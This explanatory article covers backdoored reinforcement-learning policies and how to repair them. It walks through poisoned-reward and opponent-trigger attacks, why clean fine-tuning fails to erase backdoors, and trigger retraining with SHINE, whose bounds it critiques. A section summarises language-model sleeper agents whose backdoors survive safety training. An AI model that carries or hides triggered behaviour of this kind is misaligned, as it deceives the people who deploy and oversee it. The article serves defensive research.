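# Repairing backdoored reinforcement learning policies by retraining, unlearning and pruning

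## Backdoored policies and what counts as a repair

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. This training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which in modern systems is a neural network. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a policy and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A backdoored policy performs its task about as well as one without a backdoor until the trigger appears, and then it fails or does what the attacker chose.

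Backdoors are mostly a danger in policies that someone else trained. Training a policy from scratch takes a lot of simulated experience and tuning, so practitioners increasingly use pre-trained policies from vendors and public repositories, as Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) note in *Plan2Cleanse*. A user who discovers a backdoor could discard the policy and train another. Repair aims to remove the hidden behaviour while keeping the network, which should take less work than retraining from scratch.

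### States, actions and returns

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the policy, such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a robot. Papers often write "state" for both, but the distinction matters here because some triggers change only the observation. The policy turns the observation into an action, usually by giving each possible action a probability and sampling one. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward.

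The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one game, often with later rewards discounted. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its current policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state. It measures how much better that action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

Policy-gradient training lets the policy act, estimates the advantage of each action taken, and adjusts the network's weights to make actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The version that matters most for repairs is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO updates the policy several times on each batch of experience, and it removes the incentive to move an action's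 probability further than a set ratio, typically 20 per cent, from its value before those updates. Without that limit, repeated updates on the same batch often make destructively large changes to the policy.

### How a poisoned reward plants a backdoor

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, showed that an attacker can backdoor a policy by tampering with only a few training steps. Their attacker sits between the policy and the environment during training. On those few steps, the attacker stamps a 3×3-pixel patch in the corner of the game screen and replaces the reward with +1 if the policy takes the attacker's target action and −1 if it takes any other. The actual reward is the one the game would have given, and the poisoned reward is the attacker's substitute.

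An example with a single state and invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that at some point in a game like Pong, moving up returns the ball (actual reward +1) and moving down misses it (−1). A half-trained policy moves up 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the patch is on the screen. The attacker then shows the patch and rewards down with +1 and up with −1. The patched state now has a value of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.8, so moving down has an advantage of 1 − (−0.8) = 1.8 and moving up has an advantage of −1 − (−0.8) = −0.2. Repeated updates shift probability from up to down whenever the patch is on the screen. Once the policy moves down 99 per cent of the time in the patched state, the state's value is 0.98 and the advantage of down is only 0.02, so further training changes the policy very little.

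On clean screens the policy still moves up and earns an average actual reward of 0.8. On patched screens its average is 0.01 × (+1) + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.98.

The −1 in this scheme matters as much as the +1. If the attacker had given +1 for every action on patched screens, the value of the patched state would have risen to 1, no action would have had an advantage over another, and the policy would not have learned to move down.

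Kiourti and colleagues implanted a backdoor by poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025 per cent). Across six Atari games the attack success rate, the share of triggered steps on which the policy took the target action, was 99 to 100 per cent. In Breakout, with the patch present on every step, the backdoored policy lost a life after 24 steps on average, against 723 for an ordinary policy. Without the patch, the backdoored policy lasted 660 steps and the ordinary one 613, so watching it play would not have revealed the backdoor. They also trained an untargeted version, which acts at random when the patch appears, and it lost a life after 20 steps. Because that version has no target action to count, the damage has to be measured from the return.

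### Patches and opponents

A trigger patch changes what the policy observes but not the environment itself. In Pong, for example, it doesn't move the ball. In *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), two simulated bodies race or wrestle, and the trigger is something the opponent does, which changes the environment. In the main tests, the opponent stands still for a while.

This attack trains the victim by imitation, without poisoning its reward. Wang and colleagues first trained a separate policy to lose as fast as possible by reversing the sign of the game's reward and adding a penalty for every step it stayed in play. They then generated games in which a scripted victim played to win until the trigger appeared and to lose afterwards, and trained one network to imitate that script. The network needed memory because the opponent may have finished the trigger long before the victim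 finishes losing. Each figure in the results below is based on 1,000 games.

| Game | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humans) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

In competitive games, the win rate replaces the return as the measure of performance. In the second row, the humanoid runner won far less often under the trigger, but it also lost less often because 69.3 per cent of the games ended in ties. Counting only defeats would wrongly suggest that the trigger helped.

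Repairs have mostly been tested on these two families of trigger. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls them instant and sequential, and Chen and colleagues' *Plan2Cleanse* treats a patch as a sequence of length one. This mathematically neat treatment hides a difference that matters for repair. When the trigger is a patch, the right action is the one the policy would have taken without the patch. But when the trigger is an opponent standing still, the opponent really is standing still, so the best reply may be one that the policy never used against a moving opponent.

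Backdoors can also be inserted in other ways. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes an attack through a malicious simulator that neither alters nor observes the rewards, and *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes one that writes the backdoor directly into the weights of a trained policy. A defender who receives a policy from outside usually cannot tell how it was backdoored, so it makes sense to judge a repair by how the policy behaves afterwards.

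### What the defender has

The defender usually has the policy, an environment to run it in, and a restored trigger, which is a reconstruction that may differ from the attacker's true trigger. The defender normally cannot access the training data or the poisoned reward. The main repair papers differ in what else they assume. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also gives the defender the policy's value network and a trigger-free environment. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) does not require the value network. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does not require the trigger-free environment, on the grounds that few users could build one for something like a self-driving car.

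To reconstruct a trigger patch, defenders search for the small change to the observation that most raises the policy's estimate of value, or they identify the features that drove its actions in episodes that went badly. If the trigger is a sequence of an opponent's actions, they can train a second player that is rewarded when the first player fails.

### What a repair is, and three tests for it

A repair is a change to the policy's weights. *TMT* (2026), for example, repairs policies for robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. It trains a copy of the backdoored policy to produce, with the trigger in view, the actions that the original produces without it. Other defences leave the weights unchanged, so the backdoor is still there if the defence is switched off. Some of these filter the observation before it reaches the policy, and others override the action at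 run time, as BehaviorGuard does when the policy's action probabilities stay far from normal for several steps. Plan2Cleanse makes the same distinction, sorting nine defences into four that fine-tune the policy and five that work at test time. SHINE describes "shielding" a policy, but it retrains the network and so is a repair.

A repair has to pass three separate tests:

- The triggered return, the average actual return when the true trigger is present, rises.
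- The clean return, the same average with no trigger present, holds.
- The backdoor does not come back, for instance when someone trains the policy further.

Doing nothing passes the second test. Replacing every weight with a random number would probably pass the third test, and could pass the first if the backdoored policy was designed to lose. The third test also needs its own experiment, because measurements taken on the day of the repair don't show what later training will do.

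Researchers can run the first test, which uses the true trigger, because they planted the backdoor themselves. A defender in the field has only the restored trigger, and a policy can pass with that trigger but still fail with the true one, as happened with plain retraining in the *BIRD* experiments.

How far should the triggered return rise? Kiourti and colleagues require of their attack that an ordinary policy score about the same with the patch as without it, which makes the clean return a natural target. The recovery rate expresses progress towards that target:

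recovery rate = (triggered return after − triggered return before) ÷ (clean return before − triggered return before)

The clean cost covers the second test:

clean cost = (clean return before − clean return after) ÷ clean return before

Suppose a policy scores 200 on clean screens and 20 with the trigger, and a repair changes these scores to 190 and 155. The trigger had lowered the score by 180 points and the repair restored 135 of them, so the recovery rate is 135 ÷ 180 = 75 per cent. The clean score falls by 10 ÷ 200 = 5 per cent. A recovery rate above 100 per cent need not be an error, since further training sometimes improves a policy both with and without the trigger.

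Both ratios can mislead. Clean cost is the less reliable of the two because it divides by a raw score, and many games have scores near or below zero. In a game scored from −21 to 21, a mediocre policy might average −2 before the repair and −5 after it. The formula gives 3 ÷ (−2) = −150 per cent, which looks like a large improvement even though the policy got worse. If the score had instead dropped from 0.5 to −1, the clean cost would be 300 per cent for a loss of 1.5 points.

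Moving the zero point of the scale fixes this problem. Schulman and colleagues, comparing algorithms across several tasks, rescaled every score so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. If random play in this invented game scores −20 and the best policy scores 20, then −2 becomes 0.45, −5 becomes 0.375, and the loss in clean performance is a believable 17 per cent. A simpler alternative is to divide the drop by the full range of possible scores, much as *BIRD* does when it measures how far a suspected trigger lowers the reward.

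Adding a constant to every return leaves the recovery rate unchanged, because the rate uses only differences between returns. Yuan and colleagues report a backdoored Pong policy with a clean return of 0.680 and a triggered return of −0.010. If a repair raised the triggered return to 0.5, the percentage change from its starting point would be minus 5,100 per cent, even though the return improved. The recovery rate would be a sensible 0.51 ÷ 0.69, or 74 per cent.

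The recovery rate is unreliable when the gap between clean and triggered performance is small. If a trigger lowers the win rate from 30 to 27 per cent and a repair raises it to 29, the recovery rate is two thirds. But a win rate of 30 per cent over 1,000 games has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so that recovery could easily be luck. Evaluations should always report the raw returns alongside the ratios.

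### Why remedies for classifiers do not carry over

Backdoor research began with image classifiers, and several remedies existed before anyone attacked a policy. The most direct is to stamp the restored trigger on some images, label them correctly, and continue training. As OpenAI points out, a policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions has the same structure as a classifier, taking in an observation and outputting a probability for each action. But this remedy needs correct labels, and no dataset pairs every game screen with the right move. Kiourti and colleagues faced this problem when they considered retraining as a defence. The backdoored policy supplies only its own action probabilities, and collecting new experience from the environment may bring in states that are themselves poisoned.

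So the correct action has to be found through later reward. Even in the one-state example, where the reward arrives at once, a policy that moves down 99 per cent of the time on patched screens will try moving up only once in a hundred visits. In most tasks the reward arrives later. To correct a losing game, Guo and colleagues look for the replacement action that maximises the discounted reward from that step onward, so the agent has to play on from that step for each action they replace. They also found it hard to recognise a triggered policy from its first step. Its accumulated reward fell clearly below that of a healthy policy only after about 40 steps, and their detection method waits for 50.

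Some classifier defences rest on assumptions that don't hold for policies. Activation clustering, for example, looks for a label whose inputs produce two distinct groups of activations in the network, one from clean images and one from triggered ones. Kiourti and colleagues tried it on their Breakout policy and found that clean screens alone already produced two groups for the target action. Even when 10 per cent of the sample was poisoned, the poisoned screens fell into one of the clean groups. Continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, have no classes, so a defence can't look for a wrong one. *UNIDOOR* (2025), an attack framework for both discrete and continuous actions, defines success in the continuous case by how close the action comes to the target.

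Policies also differ from classifiers in that a bad action helps determine the next state, whereas a classifier receives the next image regardless of its mistakes. Yu and colleagues warn that these dynamics can amplify small shifts in behaviour into catastrophic outcomes. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100 per cent to 10. For a classifier, that would be a 90 per cent improvement. But the backdoored Breakout policy survived for 24 triggered steps. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through that many steps without a bad action is 0.9 to the power of 24, or about 8 per cent. In a task where one bad action is enough to lose, the triggered return would barely change.

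## Continuing to train without the trigger

The least demanding repair is to go on training the policy at its ordinary task and hope that the backdoor fades. This is clean fine-tuning: further training in which the trigger never appears. It needs no restored trigger, and the user need not even suspect a backdoor. Many users will do it anyway when they adapt a downloaded policy to their own environment. (The "direct retraining" that Yuan and colleagues tested in *SHINE* is something else, because the trigger does appear in it.)

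When a neural network learns something new, the changes to its weights often damage skills it no longer uses. A policy doesn't use its backdoor on clean states, so continuing to train on those states should weaken the backdoor, but only if the training changes the weights on which the backdoor depends. In early work on image classifiers, *Fine-Pruning* (2018) found that fine-tuning alone may not be enough against sophisticated backdoors, according to a summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026).

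### A weight that clean training cannot reach

Take again the one-state game in which moving up earns +1 and moving down earns −1. Suppose the policy computes a single score for moving up:

score = w × x + v × t

Here x is an ordinary feature of the screen, equal to 1 in this state, and t is the trigger feature, equal to 1 when the patch is present and 0 otherwise. The policy moves up with probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). With w = 2.2 and v = −6.8, it moves up 90 per cent of the time on the clean screen (score 2.2) and 1 per cent of the time on the patched one (score −4.6).

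A policy-gradient update changes each weight in proportion to the advantage of the action taken, multiplied by the slope of that action's log-probability. For the two weights this gives:

change in w ∝ advantage × (u − p) × x

change in v ∝ advantage × (u − p) × t

where u is 1 if the policy moved up and 0 if it moved down. On a clean screen t is 0, so the change in v is exactly zero, whatever the policy did and however well it turned out. A million clean games leave v at −6.8. Raising the learning rate doesn't help, because it only multiplies zero by a larger number. Nor does it matter whether the training uses PPO or imitates recorded clean games. Either way v affects the result only through the score, so its gradient always contains the factor t.

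The argument extends to deep networks, many of which use neurons that output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If such a neuron becomes active only when the trigger is present, then on clean states its outgoing weights receive no gradient because its output is zero, and its incoming weights receive none because its slope is zero. A theorem in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes the same situation from the attacker's side. On clean inputs, a policy with an inactive backdoor path earns in effect the same expected return as the original policy would with the neurons on that path removed. If the clean return doesn't depend on those neurons, training on it can't correct them.

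### What can still wear a backdoor down

Some training set-ups use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, even when the weight's gradient is zero. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each update multiplies v by 0.999997. If the main task holds w at 2.2, the policy becomes equally likely to move up or down on patched screens when v has shrunk from −6.8 to −2.2. That takes ln(6.8 ÷ 2.2) ÷ 0.000003, or about 376,000 updates. Common PPO settings make 320 updates for every 2,048 steps of play, so this is about 2.4 million steps. Getting the policy to move up, the correct direction, 80 per cent of the time on patched screens takes about 4.5 million steps.

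The choice of optimiser changes this figure a great deal. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size. If the defender adds a penalty on large weights to the training objective, the penalty is the only source of gradient for v, and Adam scales that gradient up until v moves by roughly the full learning rate at every update. Now v reaches −2.2 after about 15,000 updates, or 100,000 steps of play. This repair takes little training, but it also shrinks every other weight that fine-tuning leaves idle. In a driving policy, those might include the weights that make the car brake for a hazard that did not occur during fine-tuning.

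Clean training can also change weights that both the backdoor and the main task use. In the example, the score on a patched screen is w + v, so raising w weakens the backdoor even if v doesn't change. If clean training raises w from 2.2 to 4.6, the policy moves up 99 per cent of the time on clean screens, and the share of downward moves on patched screens drops from 99 to 90 per cent. For upward and downward moves to be equally likely on patched screens, w would have to reach 6.8. But the average update to w is proportional to 2p(1 − p), which falls from 0.18 when p is 0.9 to 0.02 at 0.99 and 0.002 at 0.999. Reaching 6.8 therefore takes about nine times as many updates as reaching 4.6. Such a policy would improve a little under the trigger early in fine-tuning and then almost stop improving.

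### Tests on trained policies

Patches on a game screen come closest to the zero-gradient case, and clean fine-tuning has done almost nothing to remove backdoors triggered by them. In *BIRD*, Chen and colleagues used it as a baseline. They fine-tuned five backdoored policies for each task in the trigger-free environment, then averaged results over 1,000 games with the true trigger added to every state. In Breakout the triggered return rose from 8.0 to 10.6, against a clean return of 298 before the repair, which is a recovery rate of 0.9 per cent. The rate was also below 1 per cent in Space Invaders, Q*bert and Seaquest. Clean returns rose slightly in three of the four games and fell by 2.5 per cent in Q*bert, so testing only normal play would not have shown that the backdoor remained.

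Results for triggers in an opponent's behaviour are less consistent. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 normal episodes and trained their backdoored wrestlers and runners on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data). *BIRD* repeated the attack in three of the same four games and got nearly the same win rates under the trigger before fine-tuning. The table gives the win rates under the trigger before and after fine-tuning, with the recovery rate in brackets.

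| Game | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% → 39.0% (58%) | 22.5% → 21.5% (−4%) |
| Run to Goal (humans) | 9.9% → 5.0% (−13%) | – |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% → 23.8% (21%) | 16.5% → 18.4% (5%) |
| Sumo | 10.9% → 22.5% (67%) | 11.2% → 12.5% (7%) |

The changes Wang and colleagues report are several times larger than the sampling error of 1,000 games, so they are not explained by luck in the games played, but they might be explained by luck in the training, since the paper doesn't report how much results vary across separately fine-tuned policies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the humanoid runner got worse because it overfitted to the 1,000 episodes. They give no clean win rates after fine-tuning, so its effect on performance without the trigger is unknown. Training for another 500 epochs changed the win rates by no more than about 1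 per cent. Their explanation, which is close to the derivation above, is that normal games strengthen the winning behaviour but seldom contain the trigger, so the policy doesn't forget how to lose.

One paper trained on pre-generated episodes and the other fine-tuned in the environment, and *BIRD*'s main text doesn't give the length of its fine-tuning. A difference in procedure or training length could explain the gap. Still, *BIRD*'s near-zero figures deserve more weight because they are averages over five policies per game.

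*UNIDOOR* reports much longer runs of 1 million further steps in Acrobot, where the policy swings up a two-link chain, and 5 million in Pendulum. Fine-tuning barely affected the clean return. The attack success rate declined gradually, but the backdoor remained at the end. The paper plots these results without giving numbers.

It also tried super-fine-tuning, a remedy from image classification that repeatedly changes the learning rate during training. The attack success rate started to fall sooner than under ordinary fine-tuning but fell less overall. Performance on the main task dropped sharply and never recovered. A high learning rate disturbs the weights that the main task uses, while a weight with no gradient does not change. This disturbance probably also harms policies more than classifiers, because a damaged policy collects poor experience and then learns from it.

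*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a backdoor's slow decline. In its supply-chain attack, SCAB, a user trains a policy against an opponent downloaded from someone else. The opponent sometimes pauses for four steps as a trigger, and if the learner then makes the attacker's chosen moves, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The learner earns real rewards for those moves, so it gets into the bad habit of making them after a pause. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one such policy against normal players in Surround, a two-player Atari game. The last two columns of the table give the return when the opponent spends 5 or 30 per cent of its steps on the trigger.

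| Further steps | Attack success rate | Clean return | Return, 5% trigger | Return, 30% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| 64,000 | 78.5% | 9.5 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 76,800 | 73.1% | 9.4 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 89,600 | 72.3% | 9.6 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 102,400 | 69.7% | 9.5 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| 115,200 | 71.7% | 9.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 128,000 | 69.5% | 9.4 | 8.7 | 3.1 |

After 128,000 steps, the recovery rate was 85 per cent when the trigger took up 5 per cent of the opponent's steps, but only 29 per cent when it took up 30 per cent. The attack success rate hardly changed over the last 25,000 steps. Liu and colleagues liken fine-tuning to having the opponent show the trigger less often during the original training, and their attack works even when the trigger is rare.

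In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) also tested fine-tuning in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. They replaced 10 per cent of the records in four datasets with poisoned ones and trained policies on the result with nine algorithms. They then fine-tuned the policies on the clean records they had removed, for a tenth as long as the original training. When the trigger appeared every 20 steps, the average triggered return changed by +3.4 per cent in Hopper, +8.1 in Half-Cheetah and −0.9 in Walker2D, all simulated robots, and by +1.2 per cent in a driving task. These changes are relative to the triggered return, so they aren't recovery rates. In Half-Cheetah the trigger had reduced the return by about 23 per cent, which puts the recovery rate at very roughly a quarter. The recovery rate in Hopper and the driving task was about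 5 per cent.

Robot policies that act on camera images and instructions behave much the same way. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), clean fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 86.4 to 77.4 per cent after 1,000 steps, and to 73.4 per cent after 5,000. Over the same 5,000 steps, success on clean tasks fell from 95.2 to 90.2 per cent. Part of the drop in attack success is therefore probably due to a general loss of skill, because a robot that handles objects less well also carries out the attacker's movement less well.

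### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how each team measured the backdoor. *BIRD* showed the trigger at every step and recorded the return. With so many triggered steps, a modest fall in the attack success rate would barely change the return. *UNIDOOR* measured the attack success rate directly, so a similar fall appears as a slow decline. In the Surround table, the same fine-tuned policy looks largely repaired or mostly unrepaired depending on how often the trigger appears.

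The effect of clean training also seems to depend on the kind of trigger. A patch in the corner of a game screen never occurs in ordinary play, but an opponent's pause sometimes does. Liu and colleagues found that their own policy produced a run of four idle steps 0.7 per cent of the time against a normal opponent. If normal opponents pause about as often, then fine-tuning against them occasionally includes the trigger, and the learner is no longer rewarded for its old response. The triggers in *UNIDOOR* set one of the policy's ordinary sensor readings to a chosen value. The weights on that reading are in constant use, so clean training keeps adjusting them.

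But clean training can adjust the weights a backdoor uses without removing the backdoor. In *BAFFLE*'s three robot tasks, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values, which are very ordinary values, yet fine-tuning helped little in two of the tasks. Clean training moves shared weights only in directions that suit the clean task, which a well-trained policy already performs well. Sharing weights may even protect a backdoor. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* attributes its backdoor's survival partly to the fact that the same weights carry the backdoor and the clean behaviour, which leaves no separate component to remove.

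Longer training looks like the weakest explanation. Wang and colleagues gained nothing from 500 extra epochs, five times as many steps lowered the robot's attack success rate by only another 4 points, and 5 million steps did not fully remove the backdoor in Pendulum. The task clearly has some effect, because Wang and colleagues' recovery rates ranged from −13 to 67 per cent with the same trigger. The overlap between the trigger and ordinary experience fits the results best, although *BIRD* did not reproduce Wang and colleagues' gains, which counts against this explanation. None of these experiments varied the overlap while holding the task and the length of training fixed, so they cannot settle the question.

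### Language models

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted behaviours in language models, such as writing insecure code when a trigger appeared. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), these backdoors stayed active through PPO safety training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Later results are more varied. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* covers many ordinary backdoors in language-model agents, and further fine-tuning erased some completely, weakened others and left others intact. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a short phase of reinforcement learning restored the coding ability that an agent had lost when it acquired its backdoor, but barely changed the attack success rate. The attacker's method also affects whether a backdoor survives.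 *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) studies an attack that deliberately exploits shared weights by choosing a trigger for which clean training and backdoor training change the weights in similar directions. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless training can even make a dormant backdoor stronger.

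## Retraining with a restored trigger and the true reward

In the one-state game, clean fine-tuning never changes v, the weight on the trigger feature. When the trigger is on the screen, every action changes v, and under the game's actual reward these changes weaken the backdoor. Trigger retraining therefore trains the policy further under the actual reward while showing it the restored trigger. *UNIDOOR* describes restoring the trigger and then retraining the policy as the usual defence in reinforcement learning.

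### How trigger retraining works

The defender repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy and show it the restored trigger some of the time. If the trigger is a patch, the defender stamps it on the observation. If it is something an opponent does, the defender needs an opponent that will do it.
2. Record the actual reward. The poisoned reward existed only in the attacker's training run, so the defender doesn't need to know what it was.
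3. Estimate the advantage of each action and update the policy with PPO.
4. Limit how far the policy moves from its old behaviour on clean states.

The limit usually takes the form of a KL constraint. For a single state, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is

KL = sum over actions of old probability × ln(old probability ÷ new probability)

The KL divergence between the two policies is zero when they choose actions with the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. A KL constraint caps its average over clean states.

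The one-state game shows why the cap is useful. The policy starts with w = 2.2 and v = −6.8. On a patched screen both features equal 1, so every update changes w and v by the same amount. Raising the patched score from −4.6 to the clean score of 2.2 therefore adds 3.4 to each weight. That takes w to 5.6, so the policy moves up on clean screens 99.6 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent.

This spillover does no harm here, because up is the right move with or without the patch, but in a real game the same weights serve many states with different right moves. *UNIDOOR* also warns that performance fluctuates more often and more violently when retraining a policy than when retraining a classifier. In the example, going from 90 to 99.6 per cent gives a KL divergence of 0.24. Capping the divergence at 0.01 would stop w at 2.7, so nearly all of the repair would have to come from changing v,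 the weight that carries the backdoor.

Trigger retraining starts slowly because the average update is again proportional to p(1 − p), and p starts at 1 per cent on patched screens. With plain policy-gradient training, raising p from 1 to 50 per cent takes 89 per cent of the updates needed to raise it from 1 to 90 per cent.

### SHINE's objective and algorithm

SHINE, a method by Yuan and colleagues, carries out these steps without a trusted clean environment. The defender retrains the policy in its operating environment, where the attacker can also show the trigger. In the SHINE experiments, the true trigger appears at each step with a fixed probability, and the defender doesn't know when. The restored trigger consists of a mask m, which marks the features that seem to belong to the trigger, and a pattern T, which holds the average values of those features.

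The goal is to maximise the return in the operating environment while changing the clean return by no more than a small amount. Neither return is easy to optimise directly, so Yuan and colleagues substitute this problem:

maximise L(new) = J(old) + sum over states of ρ(s) × sum over actions of new(a|s) × A(s, a)

subject to: average KL over operating states ≤ ε, and average KL over clean states ≤ ε

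J(old) is the old policy's return in the operating environment, and ρ(s) measures how often the old policy visits state s. new(a|s) is the new policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and A(s, a) is the advantage of that action under the old policy. Yuan and colleagues set ε to 0.01.

In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy and sorts the states it visits into poisoned and clean. It compares each state's features under the mask with T and counts the state as poisoned if they differ by less than a threshold. When the trigger is an opponent's behaviour, the algorithm compares the current action with the restored trigger actions instead. After sorting the states, it computes the average KL divergence from the original policy on the clean ones, estimates L from all of them, and updates the policy with PPO.

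Mistaking a poisoned state for a clean one is much worse than the reverse, because the constraint then ties the policy to its old action in that state, which is the backdoor's action. A clean state mistaken for a poisoned one only loses the protection of the constraint.

This mistake seems especially likely when the trigger is in an opponent's behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' attack, the victim keeps losing after the trigger is finished and the opponent's actions look normal again. The sorting rule would count those states as clean and so help preserve the losing behaviour. SHINE still did well in these games, so the problem may be small in practice.

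In one test the attacker put the trigger on every state, which left no clean states to find. Yuan and colleagues made substitutes for them by masking out the restored trigger. With the trigger present, the retrained policy's return reached 0.805 in Pong and 30.3 in Breakout, slightly better than in their main tests, but it played somewhat worse without the trigger.

The repair can work only if the KL limit on operating states applies to each update separately, so that many small changes can add up. Suppose the trigger appears on a tenth of the steps and the policy takes the attacker's action on 99 per cent of those. If an average KL of 0.01 limited the total distance from the original policy, the repaired policy would still have to take the attacker's action on at least about 87 per cent of the triggered steps. The limit on clean states can apply to the whole repair, as it does in the printed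 algorithm.

### The guarantee for triggered play

Yuan and colleagues claim that retraining is guaranteed to improve the return in the operating environment. They base this claim on a result in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015). That result starts from an exact identity, in which the new policy's return equals the old policy's return plus the advantages of the new actions, summed over the states that the new policy visits.

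Before the update, the defender has data only on the states that the old policy visits, and L uses those instead. This introduces an error, because different actions lead to different states. The error needs two things to happen together: the new policy must reach different states, and it must act differently there. Each effect is at most proportional to the change in action probabilities, so their product is proportional to the square of that change. The KL divergence is at least as large as that square, which gives

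J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × maximum KL, where C = 4 × A_max × γ ÷ (1 − γ)²

A_max is the size of the largest advantage, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. The guarantee follows because the right-hand side equals J(old) when the policy is unchanged. The policy that maximises the right-hand side therefore gives it a value of at least J(old), and that policy's true return is at least as high as this value.

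The argument is sound, but it promises less than the word "improve" suggests. A policy that doesn't change at all also satisfies it.

The constant C is also very large. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, it is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 396, even though the returns of two such policies can't differ by more than 100. Schulman and colleagues point out that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm caps the KL divergence instead, and uses an average over states in place of the maximum, which they call a heuristic. SHINE makes both replacements and then uses PPO, so the guarantee covers an idealised method rather than the one Yuan and colleagues ran.

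*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the guarantee that remains when the average KL is capped at δ. A single update can lower the return by at most √(2δ) × γ × A_max ÷ (1 − γ)². For δ = 0.01 and the values above, this bound is 1,400, again far more than the largest possible loss.

In SHINE's setting, the operating environment contains the true trigger, so the argument about return doesn't depend on how well the defender restored the trigger. If a defender instead stamps a restored trigger on states in a private simulator, any guarantee covers only the restored trigger.

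### The guarantee for clean play

The other guarantee is that the clean return changes by at most a constant times the maximum KL divergence on clean states. To prove it, Yuan and colleagues split the change in return into the sum of advantages over the old policy's states and the error from visiting different states. The bound by Schulman and colleagues limits the error. Yuan and colleagues then cite a theorem by Achiam and colleagues and conclude that the sum of advantages is also at most a constant times the KL divergence.

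The cited theorem bounds only the error from visiting different states and leaves the sum of advantages unchanged, so it doesn't supply that step.

A game with one state and two actions shows that the step is wrong. One action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the game ends after one move. The old policy takes the rewarded action with probability 0.5 and the new one takes it with probability 0.5 + d, so the expected return changes by exactly d. The KL divergence between the two policies is −½ × ln(1 − 4d²), which is about 2d² for small d.

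| d | Change in return | KL divergence | Change ÷ KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0204 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 500 |

The last column grows without limit as d shrinks, so no constant makes the inequality hold for every change, and the theorem is false as stated.

Using the square root of the divergence repairs it. Let D be half the sum of the absolute changes in action probability, averaged over the clean states that the old policy visits. The old policy's average advantage in any state is zero, so the sum of advantages can come only from probability that has moved, and it is at most 2 × A_max × D ÷ (1 − γ). Achiam and colleagues' theorem limits the remaining error to 2γ × A_max × D ÷ (1 − γ)². The two terms add up to 2 × A_max × D ÷ (1 − γ)². Pinsker's inequality says that D is at most the square root of half the average KL, so

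change in clean return ≤ 2 × A_max ÷ (1 − γ)² × √(average KL ÷ 2)

In the two-action game, γ is 0 and A_max is 0.5. The bound in terms of D then equals d, so it can't be tightened there.

The original version also becomes true if we assume that every action the old policy ever takes has zero advantage. This assumption holds if the policy always takes the same action in a given state, or if it is already optimal. Changing the return then requires taking actions that the old policy never took, and the KL divergence is at least the probability of those actions. But networks trained with PPO normally give every action some probability, and few are exactly optimal.

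The correction matters when choosing the cap ε. Under the original theorem, reducing the cap by a factor of 100 would reduce the worst possible change in clean return by the same factor. With the square root, that change shrinks only by a factor of 10. At SHINE's cap of 0.01, the policy's win rate in the two-action game can fall by 7 percentage points.

Even the corrected bound is too loose to be useful for long games. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, guaranteeing that the return changes by at most 1 would require an average KL below 0.000000005. The bound also assumes that the KL is averaged over states the old policy visits in clean play, whereas SHINE samples clean-looking states from games that the trigger repeatedly interrupts.

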